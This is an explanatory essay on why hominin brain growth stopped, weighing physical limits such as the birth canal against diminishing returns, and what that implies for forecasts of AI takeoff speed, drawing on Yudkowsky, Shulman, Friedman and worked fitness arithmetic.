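# Why human intelligence stopped where it did: physical limits or diminishing returns

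## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Over the past few million years, the brains of hominins, the branch of the ape family that leads to modern humans, grew to between three and four times the size of a chimpanzee's and then stopped growing. Biologists since Darwin have mostly asked why the brain grew. People who forecast artificial intelligence have taken an interest in why it stopped, because the human brain is the only example of high general intelligence that arose without a designer. The reason it stopped might show whether greater intelligence is hard to achieve, or easy to achieve but of little benefit.

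### A large and costly brain

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the volume of the space inside the braincase, which is a close proxy for brain size and the only one that fossils preserve. The average is 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living humans, a ratio of 3.3. The 29 skulls of *Homo sapiens* from the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, average 1,499 millilitres, 3.7 times the chimpanzee figure, and 25 Neanderthal skulls average 1,415. It is therefore fair to round the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size to three for living humans and to four for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*.

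The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of an adult's energy at rest. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* gives 20–25% for humans, 8–10% for other primates and 3–5% for most other mammals. *The atlas of StW 573*, a study of an early hominin skeleton, uses another method and gives 27.0% for humans and 9.7% for chimpanzees. The brain's share is higher in children. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at 87% in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old, though estimates for newborns vary a lot, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give 60%. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* explains the brain's total energy use by its number of neurons, each of which uses about the same amount of energy in one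 species as in another. On this account, human brain tissue is not especially wasteful, but adding neurons always increases the amount of food needed.

The history of brain size complicates the idea that human intelligence "stopped". Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, pooled fourteen earlier studies and found two phases of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and one from about 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, each after a long phase with little change. Growth resumed after a pause of some 800,000 years, so a pause alone does not prove a limit. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a smoother pattern, in which brains grew within each species and faster in the later ones. The oldest known fossils of our own species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are more than a quarter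 of a million years old and already have brain volumes within today's range, as *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports. More recently, brains have shrunk. On the averages of Tattersall and colleagues, living people have brains about 11% smaller than their Pleistocene ancestors had.

### What forecasters of AI infer from this

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast this would happen. Designing AI is mental work, so a capable AI can help design a better one, which can help design one better still. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion". Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

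Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrowed a number from nuclear engineering to lay out the options. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron gives rise. Below one, the reaction dies away. The first critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for the operators to shut it down. In a bomb k is around 2.3. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration and not as evidence, but the three cases carry over to AI:

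- With k below one, smarter machines yield ever smaller further gains, and progress fizzles.
- With k slightly above one, AI speeds up the whole economy by degrees. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted doubling times for world output of between a month and a year, which is drastic but leaves people some chance to react.
- With k well above one, a single system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. This is a "hard takeoff".

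Evolution is one of the few sources of evidence about k. The ebook chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes the usual inference that the human level is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but an accident of evolution, due to such things as slow neurons and a narrow birth canal. It also cites metabolism as a limit on the brain's size. Machines do not share these biological limits. If they were all that held intelligence back, further increases in intelligence should keep bringing benefits, and takeoff could be fast.

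The reply is that pelvises, diets and the timing of birth also evolve. If a little more intelligence had led to many more surviving children, natural selection would have favoured a wider pelvis or a gut that used less energy, so the remaining reproductive gain from intelligence must have been modest. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, made a version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing "a pretty close balance between the costs and the benefits" of greater cognitive ability. Shulman is not sceptical of fast takeoff, and in the same interview he set out a model of an intelligence explosion. Accepting the reply does not by itself commit anyone to expecting a slow takeoff.

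### What "intelligence" means, and why brain size is a rough stand-in

Intelligence here means performance across many mental tasks, such as grasping new ideas, learning from experience, reasoning and planning. Psychologists try to capture how people differ in these abilities with a few related concepts. The best known is general intelligence, or g, which Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* also calls general cognitive ability. IQ tests measure it by comparing people with one another. The average score is 100, and one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points.

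Extinct species such as *Homo erectus* can't take intelligence tests. For almost all of human evolution, the evidence consists of skulls, stone tools and a few other remains, so researchers have to use brain size as a poor proxy for ability. Among living people, the correlation between brain size and test scores is 0.25 to 0.3 by Shulman's figures and about 0.4 by those of Bostrom and colleagues, which means that size accounts for about 6% to 16% of the variation in scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* points out that, across species, the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex predicts intelligence better than brain size does. Crows and parrots, for example, are very clever despite their tiny brains, which are full of tiny neurons. Skulls don't show how densely the neurons were packed.

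The archaeological record gives little support to the idea that brain size and ability rose together. Tattersall and colleagues note that small-brained australopiths made the first stone tools, before about 2.8 million years ago, and that australopith brains did not get bigger at that time or afterwards. Brain organisation also changed. The Jebel Irhoud people had brains of modern volume, but their braincases were long and low, while those of living people are rounded. Brains could even shrink while thinking improves, if the same work comes to need less tissue. Fossils are therefore fairly good evidence of when brains stopped growing, but much weaker evidence of when, or whether, intelligence stopped increasing.

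### From brain size to offspring, and to technology

Natural selection favors a larger brain only if it increases fitness, which is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. Yudkowsky separates the link between brain size and fitness into two steps. The cognitive return on brain size is how much thinking ability improves when the brain gets larger. The fitness return on cognition is how much survival and reproduction improve when thinking ability improves.

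A larger brain's effect on reproduction is the product of two steps, from brain tissue to ability and from ability to surviving children. As an invented example, if a brain 10% larger raises ability by 0.3 SD, and a full SD of ability raises the number of surviving children by 5%, then the larger brain raises that number by 1.5%, minus whatever is lost to feeding it. If either figure were a tenth as large, the gain would be 0.15%. A species whose brain has stopped growing may therefore have hit weak returns because extra tissue adds little ability or because extra ability adds few children, and its skulls would look the same in both cases. Yudkowsky's example of weak returns at the second step is the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation the cleverest man of the twentieth century, who had one child.

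Models of brain evolution use much the same chain. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, for instance, assumes that a larger brain lowers fitness because it needs more calories, makes birth harder and takes longer to develop. It also assumes that a larger brain can store and manage more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge raises fitness through more offspring or fewer early deaths. An animal may discover this knowledge itself or learn it from others.

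The technological return is how much more a society or project can invent, build or earn when thinking ability improves. It need not match any change in how many children people have. If someone invents a better fish trap and the neighbours copy it, the whole camp eats better, and the neighbours' children benefit along with the inventor's. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes how culture passes on part of what each generation learns. Such gains accumulate without any genetic change. The two returns can also change differently over time. Hanson suggested in Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?* that people with high IQs probably gained large advantages only in the recent era of cheap energy, and that their choice to have fewer children lowers the advantage today.

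### Marginal return, total return and equilibrium

Much of the argument about why brains stopped growing depends on the distinction in economics between total and marginal returns. The total return on something is the gain from having all of it, while the marginal return is the gain from one more small unit. The brain's total return is enormous, since losing the whole brain would be fatal, but we can't infer from this how much a little more cortex would add.

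Suppose an imaginary animal can grow its brain in steps of 100 millilitres. Each step reduces its surviving offspring by 0.2, because the extra brain tissue uses food that could have gone into milk or muscle. Before subtracting that loss, the first step adds one offspring. Each later step still adds something, but only half as much as the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns.

| Brain size | Offspring gained by the last step | Cost of the last step | Net gain of the last step | Net gain of the whole brain |
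|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ml | 1.000 | 0.2 | +0.800 | 0.800 |
| 200 ml | 0.500 | 0.2 | +0.300 | 1.100 |
| 300 ml | 0.250 | 0.2 | +0.050 | 1.150 |
| 400 ml | 0.125 | 0.2 | −0.075 | 1.075 |

Selection enlarges this animal's brain to 300 millilitres and no further. Variants with somewhat larger brains leave more descendants when the usual size is 200 millilitres, and variants with smaller brains do when it is 400. If brain size could vary continuously instead of in steps of 100 millilitres, it would settle where a slight increase added as much fitness as it took away. A population at that point is in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no small available genetic change would raise fitness. Yudkowsky states this condition in terms of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. At equilibrium, an extra unit of ATP adds about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system, because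 otherwise selection would shift energy from one to the other.

At equilibrium, the marginal benefit of more brain tissue equals its marginal fitness penalty, so the net gain is zero. The benefit itself can still be large. If adding a little more tissue carries a heavy penalty, the last bit added must have been very useful, or selection would have removed it.

Suppose the same animal has a narrow pelvis that lets no head through with more than 200 millilitres of brain. Its brain size stops increasing at 200, although the next step would have added a net 0.05 offspring. The pelvis is then a binding constraint, which means that brain size would change if the limit moved. This 0.05 is roughly what economists call the shadow price, the gain in fitness from loosening the limit a little. If the pelvis were narrower still and stopped the increase at 100 millilitres, the next step would have added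 0.30, six times as much. Heads barely fit in both cases, so proof that human heads barely fit would not show how much fitness a slightly larger brain would have added.

Biologists often assume equilibrium. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) calls the assumption standard in behavioural ecology and life history theory, though the latest version of the model it discusses drops the assumption and follows brain size as it evolves. The assumption calls for caution in the human case, because a brain that grew for most of the past 700,000 years and then shrank may not have been at its optimum for long, if ever. The definition of equilibrium also covers only small changes that are available, and a much better brain might require several mutations that are unhelpful on their own.

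### Five positions and the facts that divide them

Five answers to the puzzle are in play.

1. Physical limits on head size and energy stopped a trait that was still paying well, so intelligence beyond the human level may pay well too.
2. Even if those limits were binding, evolution could have loosened them at a price, so the payoff to more intelligence must have been modest.
3. Larger brains add less and less thinking, and growth stopped because the extra tissue had little left to give.
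4. Evolution had not finished, or could not reach a better design by small steps, so the human level is not an optimum of any kind.
5. Reproductive payoff is the wrong measure, because the number of children that intelligence brings says little about what it brings to science, industry or AI research.

Some of these views are compatible. Someone can hold that the reproductive payoff was modest and also that it is the wrong thing to measure, which is close to Shulman's position.

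The dispute over physical limits is about how easily pelvises, birth and diet could have changed, and the evidence on that comes from fossils and birth records. Comparisons of brains of different sizes bear on whether extra tissue still improves thinking. Ancient DNA can show whether selection was still raising cognitive ability in the last ten thousand years, as it should have been if evolution was unfinished, and parish registers and modern surveys show whether cleverer people had more children. None of this settles how useful intelligence is to a laboratory or an economy, because that evidence has to come from societies that have them.

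## The case that physical limits stopped a trait that was still paying

The view that physical limits stopped human intelligence from increasing further depends on two claims. The benefits of extra intelligence must have outweighed its drawbacks for as long as brains were growing, and something other than a fall in its usefulness, such as the width of the birth canal, must have ended the growth. Yudkowsky argues carefully for the first claim in the part of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on returns on brain size, but he is much less sure of the second.

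### Why a more efficient brain got bigger

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between a human and a chimpanzee lies in the brain's "algorithms", the procedures its circuits carry out, and only a little in its size. He argues that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain four times had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He therefore sees hominin history as a series of improvements in algorithms, and asks how each one should have affected brain size.

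If a mutation lets a brain that uses 20% of the body's energy do the same work on 19%, the body can use the saved energy for anything, including the immune system, muscle or more thinking. If more thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and do its old job with less energy. Yudkowsky's example is a hunter who can already outwit a deer. Outwitting it more thoroughly brings in no extra meat, so more efficient circuits lead to a smaller brain.

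A bottleneck inside the brain could have the same effect. Suppose every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit and each later one takes one more than the last. With 54 units of work, you can make nine meals, using 45 units for the hot dogs and nine for the buns. If buns took no work, you would have nine units left over, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so you could still make only nine meals. Likewise, making one part of the brain more efficient does little for thinking if thinking also depends on another part that scales badly.

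As hominin brains grew, they used more energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may want so much more of it that they spend more on light in total. Yudkowsky concludes that while hominin brains were growing, larger brains substantially improved cognition and better cognition substantially improved fitness.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one shows where the line falls between growing and shrinking. Let a brain of size B do aB units of thinking, where a is its efficiency, and let each unit of size cost c in fitness. Write V′ for the fitness gained from one more unit of thinking. The best size is the one at which the last bit of brain just pays for itself:

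a × V′(aB) = c

If efficiency doubles, the effect on B depends on how fast V′ falls as the animal does more thinking. The table assumes that V′ falls by the same proportion each time thinking doubles.

| Value of the next unit of thinking, after thinking doubles | Brain size, after efficiency doubles | Total thinking, after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 71% of its old value | × 2.00 | × 4.00 |
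| 50% of its old value | × 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| 25% of its old value | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

Returns diminish in every row. The brain grows if doubling the amount of thinking reduces the value of the next unit by less than half, and shrinks if it reduces that value by more than half. Brain growth while algorithms were improving therefore rules out steeply diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky claims only that. Returns could still have diminished throughout the period of growth.

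The argument has a gap, because brains can also grow when they need less energy to run, and a fall in c enlarges the brain in all three rows. This is unlikely to be the whole story if returns diminished steeply. For the brain to grow fourfold, c would have to fall to a sixteenth of its value in the bottom row, but only to half in the top row. A change in the value of thinking is harder to exclude. If rivals become cleverer, each animal may need more brain just to keep its place, and brains will grow even where returns diminish steeply. Under any of these explanations, extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. The stronger conclusion, that its value fell only gently, follows only if better algorithms were the main cause of the growth.

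Yudkowsky also suggests that size and algorithms raised each other's value. A million-dollar change that improves everything a company does by 1% is worth buying for a company worth a billion dollars, but not for one worth ten million. Similarly, a better circuit is worth more in a larger brain. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a population and is half as likely to spread at all, so in a spider-sized brain, many of the improvements that led to human thought might have been worth too little for selection to spread them.

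If such a feedback loop drove hominin evolution, the benefit of a slightly larger brain may have been greater late in the process than early on, and only an outside limit would have stopped the loop. This is the most favourable reading of the record for the physical-limits position. Yudkowsky considers the loop possible but sees very little way to quantify it.

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of evolution. He says the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were far harder than the last. The comparison is, as he admits, "incredibly oversimplified". Fossils show how much time passed but not how strong selection was, and he thinks it was probably getting stronger. If so, a steady pace would mean that improvements were getting harder to find.

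### The birth canal in the takeoff debate

The physical limit usually proposed is the size of the birth canal. Human babies do reach that limit, according to an essay in Inference, a science review. The traditional explanation is that walking upright restricts the shape of the pelvis, so as selection for intelligence enlarged the brain, mothers had to give birth earlier, to more helpless babies. But preterm birth is a leading cause of infant death, which suggests, according to the essay, that the timing of birth has also settled at an equilibrium.

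The same essay describes a model by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd that would further support the physical-limits position. In the model, larger brains lead to earlier births, and babies born earlier are more helpless and need more intelligent parents, which favours still larger brains. The fitness benefit of intelligence would then have been rising just as head size reached the limit set by the pelvis.

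In 2023 the birth canal came up in an argument about AI on LessWrong, an internet forum. Jacob Cannell had argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's combination of speed, energy use and memory bandwidth is close to the best that physics allows, and had used this to draw conclusions about how explosively AI could improve. Some readers offered prize money to anyone who could check the physics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that the contest drew over a hundred technical comments, and that its organiser, who had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view, became much more sceptical.

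One critic in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* was willing to grant that the brain is efficient within its limits, but denied that this is much evidence about AI takeoff, because engineers work under different limits. A single constraint that is "very binding for brains, but totally tractable for engineered hardware" would be enough to let AI far outperform brains. The critic's standard examples were the birth canal and the need to make everything out of cells. The critic added that brains have generally grown in recent evolutionary history and that constraints like the birth canal hold them back locally, so anyone who gets around the birth canal can keep making brains bigger. Another commenter imagined warehouses of brains in vats, "each far larger (and hence smarter)" than a brain that somebody has to carry.

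The critic's general point about engineers seems right. The birth canal is a poor example of it, partly because skulls have been getting smaller since the ice ages, which contradicts the premise about recent growth. The critic also listed brain size among the traits that evolution had not had time to finish. That explanation competes with the birth canal, because if evolution ran out of time, the canal had not yet stopped the growth.

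The "hence" in the remark about vats also relies on the assumption that more tissue means more intelligence. Cannell disputed this in the same debate, arguing that the human brain is already too big for the amount of experience in one lifetime.

Other participants asked which limit actually constrained the brain. ADifferentAnonymous, a pseudonymous commenter, read Cannell as showing that a smaller brain would be possible but that cooling it would take a lot of an animal's resources. If the brain were bulky only because evolution had optimized it poorly, the commenter would have expected similar inefficiencies elsewhere, and a faster takeoff. A brain close to its physical limits removes that reason to expect a fast takeoff but gives the critic another, because engineers are not bound by the same limits.

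Cooling looks like a weak candidate by another forum commenter's arithmetic. About 45 litres of blood flow through the brain each hour, enough to carry off some 160 watts while warming by about 3°C, and the brain produces only about 20 watts. The commenter thought that space in the skull was a tighter limit, and pointed to the fontanelles, the soft gaps between the bones of a baby's skull. Leaving a brain so poorly protected must be dangerous, so the room to grow is presumably valuable. This inference is reasonable, but it concerns the growth that babies' brains already undergo, and the commenter gave no figure for the benefit of a still larger brain.

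### Limits that evolution could not have loosened

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) mentions the skull as one of several hardware limits. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary, digital minds could use components ten million times faster than neurons and pass signals between them about two million times faster. They could also have many more components than our brains, which have to fit in our skulls. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second at their fastest. The page is an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

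Slow neurons support this position better than narrow hips do. Mutation could always have produced a somewhat wider pelvis, so one can ask why selection did not favour it. But no small mutation turns nerve fibres into copper wires, so we can't infer from their absence how useful they would have been.

But slow neurons can't easily explain why brains stopped growing when they did, because every ancestor of ours with a brain had them. They can matter more as a brain gets larger. Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, looks at the limits physics would impose even if evolution had solved the birth canal problem. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. A delay of that kind would make each extra bit of brain less useful, so it would be both a physical limit and a diminishing cognitive return on brain size. A machine with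 faster connections could escape much of it.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It also notes that groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have often turned small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance over others. It stresses that they did so without significant differences in their brains. This is good evidence that technology and planning bring power, but because the brains were alike, it can't show what a better brain would have added.

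### Yudkowsky's doubts about the limit

Yudkowsky accepts that the birth canal adequately explains why no mutants have heads three times the normal size, even if such heads would bring superintelligence. But he doubts that ordinary heads are "hard up against this sort of wall", because some people have heads well above average size and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He infers that there has probably been no strong selection for larger brains, as such, in very recent evolutionary history. Short versions of the argument tend to skip the question of whether ordinary heads are at the limit, and conclude directly from difficult births that greater intelligence was still an advantage.

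The point about large-headed people is weaker than it looks. If a larger head makes a difficult birth somewhat more likely, selection will act against it even though most births of large-headed babies go well. Much of the brain's growth also comes after birth, so an adult with a large head may not have had a large one at birth. But this growth after birth doesn't help the case for physical limits, because it means that adult brains could have become larger without larger newborns, though this would have required more growth in childhood.

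In a footnote, Yudkowsky goes further and finds it plausible that the fitness return on cognition has levelled off so sharply that recent improvements in efficiency reduced the total resources the brain uses, whereas earlier improvements increased them. People need not have become stupider, and may even have become cleverer. He writes that this would mean the return on either cognition or brain size had levelled off significantly compared with earlier times, but he can't tell which.

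He also doesn't think brain size among living people settles the matter. Larger brains go with somewhat higher test scores, but good childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could cause both. He can at least rule out that a 25% larger brain automatically makes a superintelligence, because people with such brains exist and are not superintelligent. He says he thinks he knows "relatively little" about increased size in general.

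In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter called the footnote circular. The commenter argued that we have no measurements of past fitness, so a change in brain size shows a change in the fitness return on cognition only if we define fitness by brain size. The commenter also suspected that the most important developments in our genus had nothing to do with brain size.

Strictly speaking, the reasoning isn't circular. Yudkowsky infers fitness from brain size by assuming that selection keeps the brain near its best size, much as economists infer how much people value bread from how much they buy at a given price. The commenter also didn't address a possibility the footnote leaves open, that the cognitive return on brain size levelled off.

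But the objection is right that inferring returns from skull size has a real weakness. If skulls are the only evidence, growth counts as a sign of good returns and shrinkage as a sign of poor ones, so no series of skulls could show that the method was wrong. The method also overlooks other causes of shrinkage, since brains would shrink if food became scarcer or bodies smaller, even if thinking was as useful as before. An independent measure of fitness, such as the number of children people had, would provide a proper test.

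The Jevons argument has the same weakness, because it also infers the returns to intelligence from brain size. Anyone who uses the growth of hominin brains to show that intelligence was beneficial has to take their later shrinkage seriously as evidence that the benefit of larger brains fell.

### The return at the point where growth stopped

If selection drove the trend in brain size, then enlarging the brain was worthwhile at 600 millilitres, at 900 and at 1,200. At 1,500, the benefits of a few more millilitres might have been twice as great as the drawbacks or barely equal to them, and we can't tell which from the skulls, just as we couldn't from the imaginary animal's narrow pelvis. The physical-limits position is right only if the first case holds, and the Jevons argument gives no reason to prefer that case to the second. The later shrinkage is some evidence against the first case, since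 selection that still favoured larger brains should have kept heads as large as the birth canal allowed, unless the canal became narrower or large brains became harder to feed.

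## The case that a binding limit still means a modest payoff

In a 2023 interview, Patel asked Carl Shulman why all humans aren't as smart as the smartest humans if intelligence is so powerful. Patel understood that a mother's hips limit the size of her baby's head, but he would have expected evolution to find a way around that. Shulman rejected the premise because, going by the numbers, a bigger brain was not clearly worth having. If he is right, the birth canal can tightly limit head size even though a slightly larger brain would have brought little gain.

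### Shulman's arithmetic

Shulman began with the body's other uses for the energy. For most of history a very large share of people died of infectious disease, so food that went into the immune system saved lives directly. Hunters needed muscle to throw a spear hard, however well they had planned the hunt. Famines also killed people, partly by making them more vulnerable to disease, and someone who needed 20% less food was much more likely to survive one.

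Shulman then estimated the effect of doubling the brain's size. One SD of brain size is about 10%, and he counted a doubling as eight SD. A doubling is ten SD if every SD adds the same volume and about seven if every SD multiplies the volume by 1.1, so eight is a fair compromise. With a correlation of 0.25 between brain size and test scores, a person whose brain is one SD larger scores 0.25 SD higher on average. Eight SD of brain size would therefore add about two SD of ability, or 30 IQ points, but the brain's share of the body's energy would rise from 20% to 40%.

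That 40% assumes that the person eats no more than before. If a brain that uses 20 of the body's 100 units of energy doubles in size, it uses 40 and leaves 60 for the rest of the body instead of 80. If the person eats enough to make up the difference, the total rises to 120 and the brain uses a third of it. Doubling the brain therefore means either a quarter less energy for everything else or 20% more food. In the second case, each of the two extra SD of ability has to bring in about 10% more food to supply the extra energy the brain uses.

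Shulman doubted that it would. Even in modern society, which rewards cognitive ability highly, he put the average return in income at "only one or two percent", and he said that five or ten percent would have suggested otherwise. He did not say whether this return was per SD or per IQ point. If it is per SD, a doubled brain raises income by 2–4%, far less than the 20% it needs. If it is per IQ point, 30 points raise income by 35–81%, well above the 20%. The figure needs checking against earnings data, and even the right figure would describe salaries in a rich economy, which may be a poor guide to how much food a clever hunter brought home.

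Doubling the brain is also too large a change to test Shulman's conclusion that more investment in the brain was "not a slam dunk" at the margin. Natural selection works on small differences, and when returns diminish, a doubling can do more harm than good even if a 5% increase would be a net benefit. Testing his conclusion requires an estimate of what a small increase would have gained and lost.

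### Friedman's three margins

In *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?* (2024), the economist David Friedman reached a similar position from economic theory. He expected intelligence to settle at an equilibrium if its reproductive advantage shrinks as people get smarter. He suggested that lower reliability might be a drawback of greater intelligence, besides the energy the brain uses. A high-end sports car performs well only if everything in it is exactly right, so it spends a lot of time in the repair shop. Genes that could produce a genius might likewise produce "an idiot or a lunatic nine times out of ten".

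Friedman also proposed that clever people are better at putting their own happiness ahead of spreading their genes, for instance by using contraception. This can't have done much to stop the brain growing in the Pleistocene, since reliable contraception is recent, as he pointed out in a follow-up post.

Two readers told Friedman that he had left out childbirth. He replied in *Comments on my Previous Post* that humans face a three-way constraint. A baby must be mature enough to survive outside the womb, its mother's pelvis must be narrow enough for her to run, and the baby's skull must fit through that pelvis. "We solve it by pushing on all three", he wrote. Human newborns are less developed than newborn kittens, women have wider hips than men and, in his view, run less well as a result, and human births are more dangerous than those of other mammals.

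If one of these ways of making room for the head had reduced fitness much less than the others, selection would have favored it until that advantage disappeared. At equilibrium, the last bit of room reduces fitness by the same amount whether it comes from a wider pelvis, an earlier birth or a riskier one. The limit on head size is then a loss of fitness that grows as heads get larger. Friedman once planned a story in which marsupial aliens see Earth's skyscrapers and look for the marsupials who built them. They are sure that only marsupials could evolve intelligence, because only marsupials can give birth early and finish the baby's growth in a pouch.

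A long childhood gives humans much of what a pouch would, but how much an animal loses by developing slowly depends on how dangerous its life is. Shulman gave the example of a small animal with an even chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, only about one in a thousand lives to 30 months, so almost none would live to use a brain that took that long to train. Large, long-lived animals lose much less by delaying the benefit.

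Some of Friedman's readers thought that very clever people do badly because they can't get on with anyone else. He replied that this could slow the rise of intelligence but not cap it. In a population with an average IQ of 100, an IQ of 150 might be a handicap, but if 115 is an advantage, the average will rise. Once it reaches 115, an IQ of 130 becomes an advantage, and so on. Only disadvantages that don't shift with the average, such as the need for more food and the danger of birth, can stop the process.

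### What a standing limit shows

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let x be brain size, B(x) the total benefit of a brain of that size and C(x) its total running cost, both measured in fitness. B′ and C′ are the benefit and cost of one more small unit. With nothing in the way, selection enlarges the brain until B′ equals C′. Now suppose that hips cap the brain at size k, where one more unit would still have paid. The shadow price of the cap, written λ, is the net gain from that forgone unit:

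λ = B′(k) − C′(k)

Biologists have long used this mathematics. Lloyd and Venable (1992), in *Some properties of natural selection with single and multiple constraints*, showed that when a single limit such as an energy budget governs several traits, the last unit spent on each must add the same fitness. Yudkowsky's comparison of the brain with the immune system is an example. But Lloyd and Venable also found that when there is more than one limit, the rule holds for any two traits that share one binding limit and are subject to no other. The brain and the immune system both need energy, but the brain also needs room in the pelvis. If the pelvis limits brain size, an extra unit of energy could add far more fitness in the brain than in the immune system, and the gap would persist. Defenders of the physical-limits position need this possibility.

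The reply is that the pelvis can change too. Let p be the price in fitness of raising the cap by one unit, whether through wider hips, earlier birth or more deaths in labour. Raising the cap gains λ and costs p, so selection raises it for as long as λ is larger. As the brain grows, λ usually falls and p usually rises, and the process stops when they meet:

B′(k) − C′(k) = p

If even the first bit of loosening cost more than it gained, the cap never moved and λ is below p. A cap that is still standing at equilibrium therefore shows that λ is at most p, and nothing more. Moving C′ to the other side gives a ceiling on the benefit itself:

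B′(k) ≤ C′(k) + p

The imaginary animal's pelvis stopped its brain at 200 millilitres, when the next step would have added a net 0.05 offspring. If widening the pelvis reduced offspring by 0.02, selection would widen it and the brain would grow to 300 millilitres. The narrow pelvis can last only if widening it would reduce offspring by at least 0.05. If the pelvis instead stopped the brain at 100 millilitres, where the next step is worth 0.30, the reduction would have to be at least 0.30. A biologist who knew that widening the pelvis would reduce offspring by 0.06 could conclude that the next step was worth no more than 0.06.

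So we can't infer a small payoff merely because the limit is still there, or a large one from how tightly heads fit. The forgone gain must have been small if loosening the limit would have done little harm, but it could have been large or small if the harm would have been great.

### A worked example

Suppose that a brain 10% larger, which is one SD, adds 0.25 SD of ability. It raises the body's energy needs at rest by 2%, since the brain uses a fifth of the total. Suppose that this reduces the number of surviving children by 1% (C′), and that deaths in childbirth caused by the larger head reduce fitness by another 0.5% (p). If brains stopped growing at this point, the extra 0.25 SD of ability can't have been worth more than the combined 1.5% of fitness, so a full SD can't have been worth more than four times that, or 6%.

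The 1% for food and the 0.5% for births are both guesses, but a little evidence bears on the figure for births. *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* attributes about one in seven maternal deaths in Ethiopia to obstructed labour, in which the baby can't get through the birth canal. If 2% of births killed the mother before modern medicine, and obstructed labour caused the same share of those deaths, it would have killed the mother in about 0.3% of births. If women had six births each, and a mother who died lost on average half the children she would have had, a head size that raised that risk by two-fifths would reduce fitness by roughly 0.5%, counting the babies who died with their mothers.

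The ceiling moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Ability gained from a 10% larger brain | Fitness cost of the larger brain | Most that one SD of ability could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 SD | 1.5% | 6% |
| 0.25 SD | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.25 SD | 5% | 20% |
| 0.40 SD | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.10 SD | 1.5% | 15% |
| 0.40 SD | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.10 SD | 5% | 50% |

The highest ceiling is about forty times the lowest, and every row is consistent with a brain that has stopped growing. The less ability extra brain tissue provides, the more each SD of ability could have been worth, because gaining it would have required more tissue. Evidence that larger brains add little thinking ability would therefore weaken the case that this ability had a modest payoff.

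Even 6% per SD would be strong selection if nothing opposed it. Biologists estimate how far a trait's average moves in one generation by multiplying the gain in fitness per SD by the trait's heritability. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genes parents pass on. With a heritability of 0.5, a 6% gain per SD raises average ability by 0.03 SD per generation. At that rate, the average rises by one SD, or 15 IQ points, in 33 generations, less than a thousand years.

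This makes it hard to argue that the true value was near the ceiling. Most of the differences in people's test scores have causes other than brain size, some of them genetic. Variants that raised ability without enlarging the head would not have been limited by the birth canal. If they had no drawbacks and each SD had been worth 6%, average ability would have risen by more than a hundred SD in 100,000 years, which is absurd.

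Something must have held those other routes back. They may have had drawbacks, such as Friedman's loss of reliability. New harmful mutations may have undone the gains, as Shulman suggested, or ability may have been worth much less than 6%. The way of gaining ability that reduced fitness the least sets the upper limit on what more ability was worth, and there is no particular reason to think that way was a bigger head. This makes the reply stronger than the arithmetic of hips and calories alone suggests, because a defender of the physical-limits position also has to explain why better wiring had serious drawbacks.

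### What difficult births imply about the payoff

In *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*, Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues (2016) used the danger of birth to estimate the strength of the selection behind it. They began by asking why the human pelvis has not become wider. Labour is obstructed in 3–6% of births worldwide, mostly because the baby is too big for the mother's pelvis, and without medical care this often kills or injures one or both of them.

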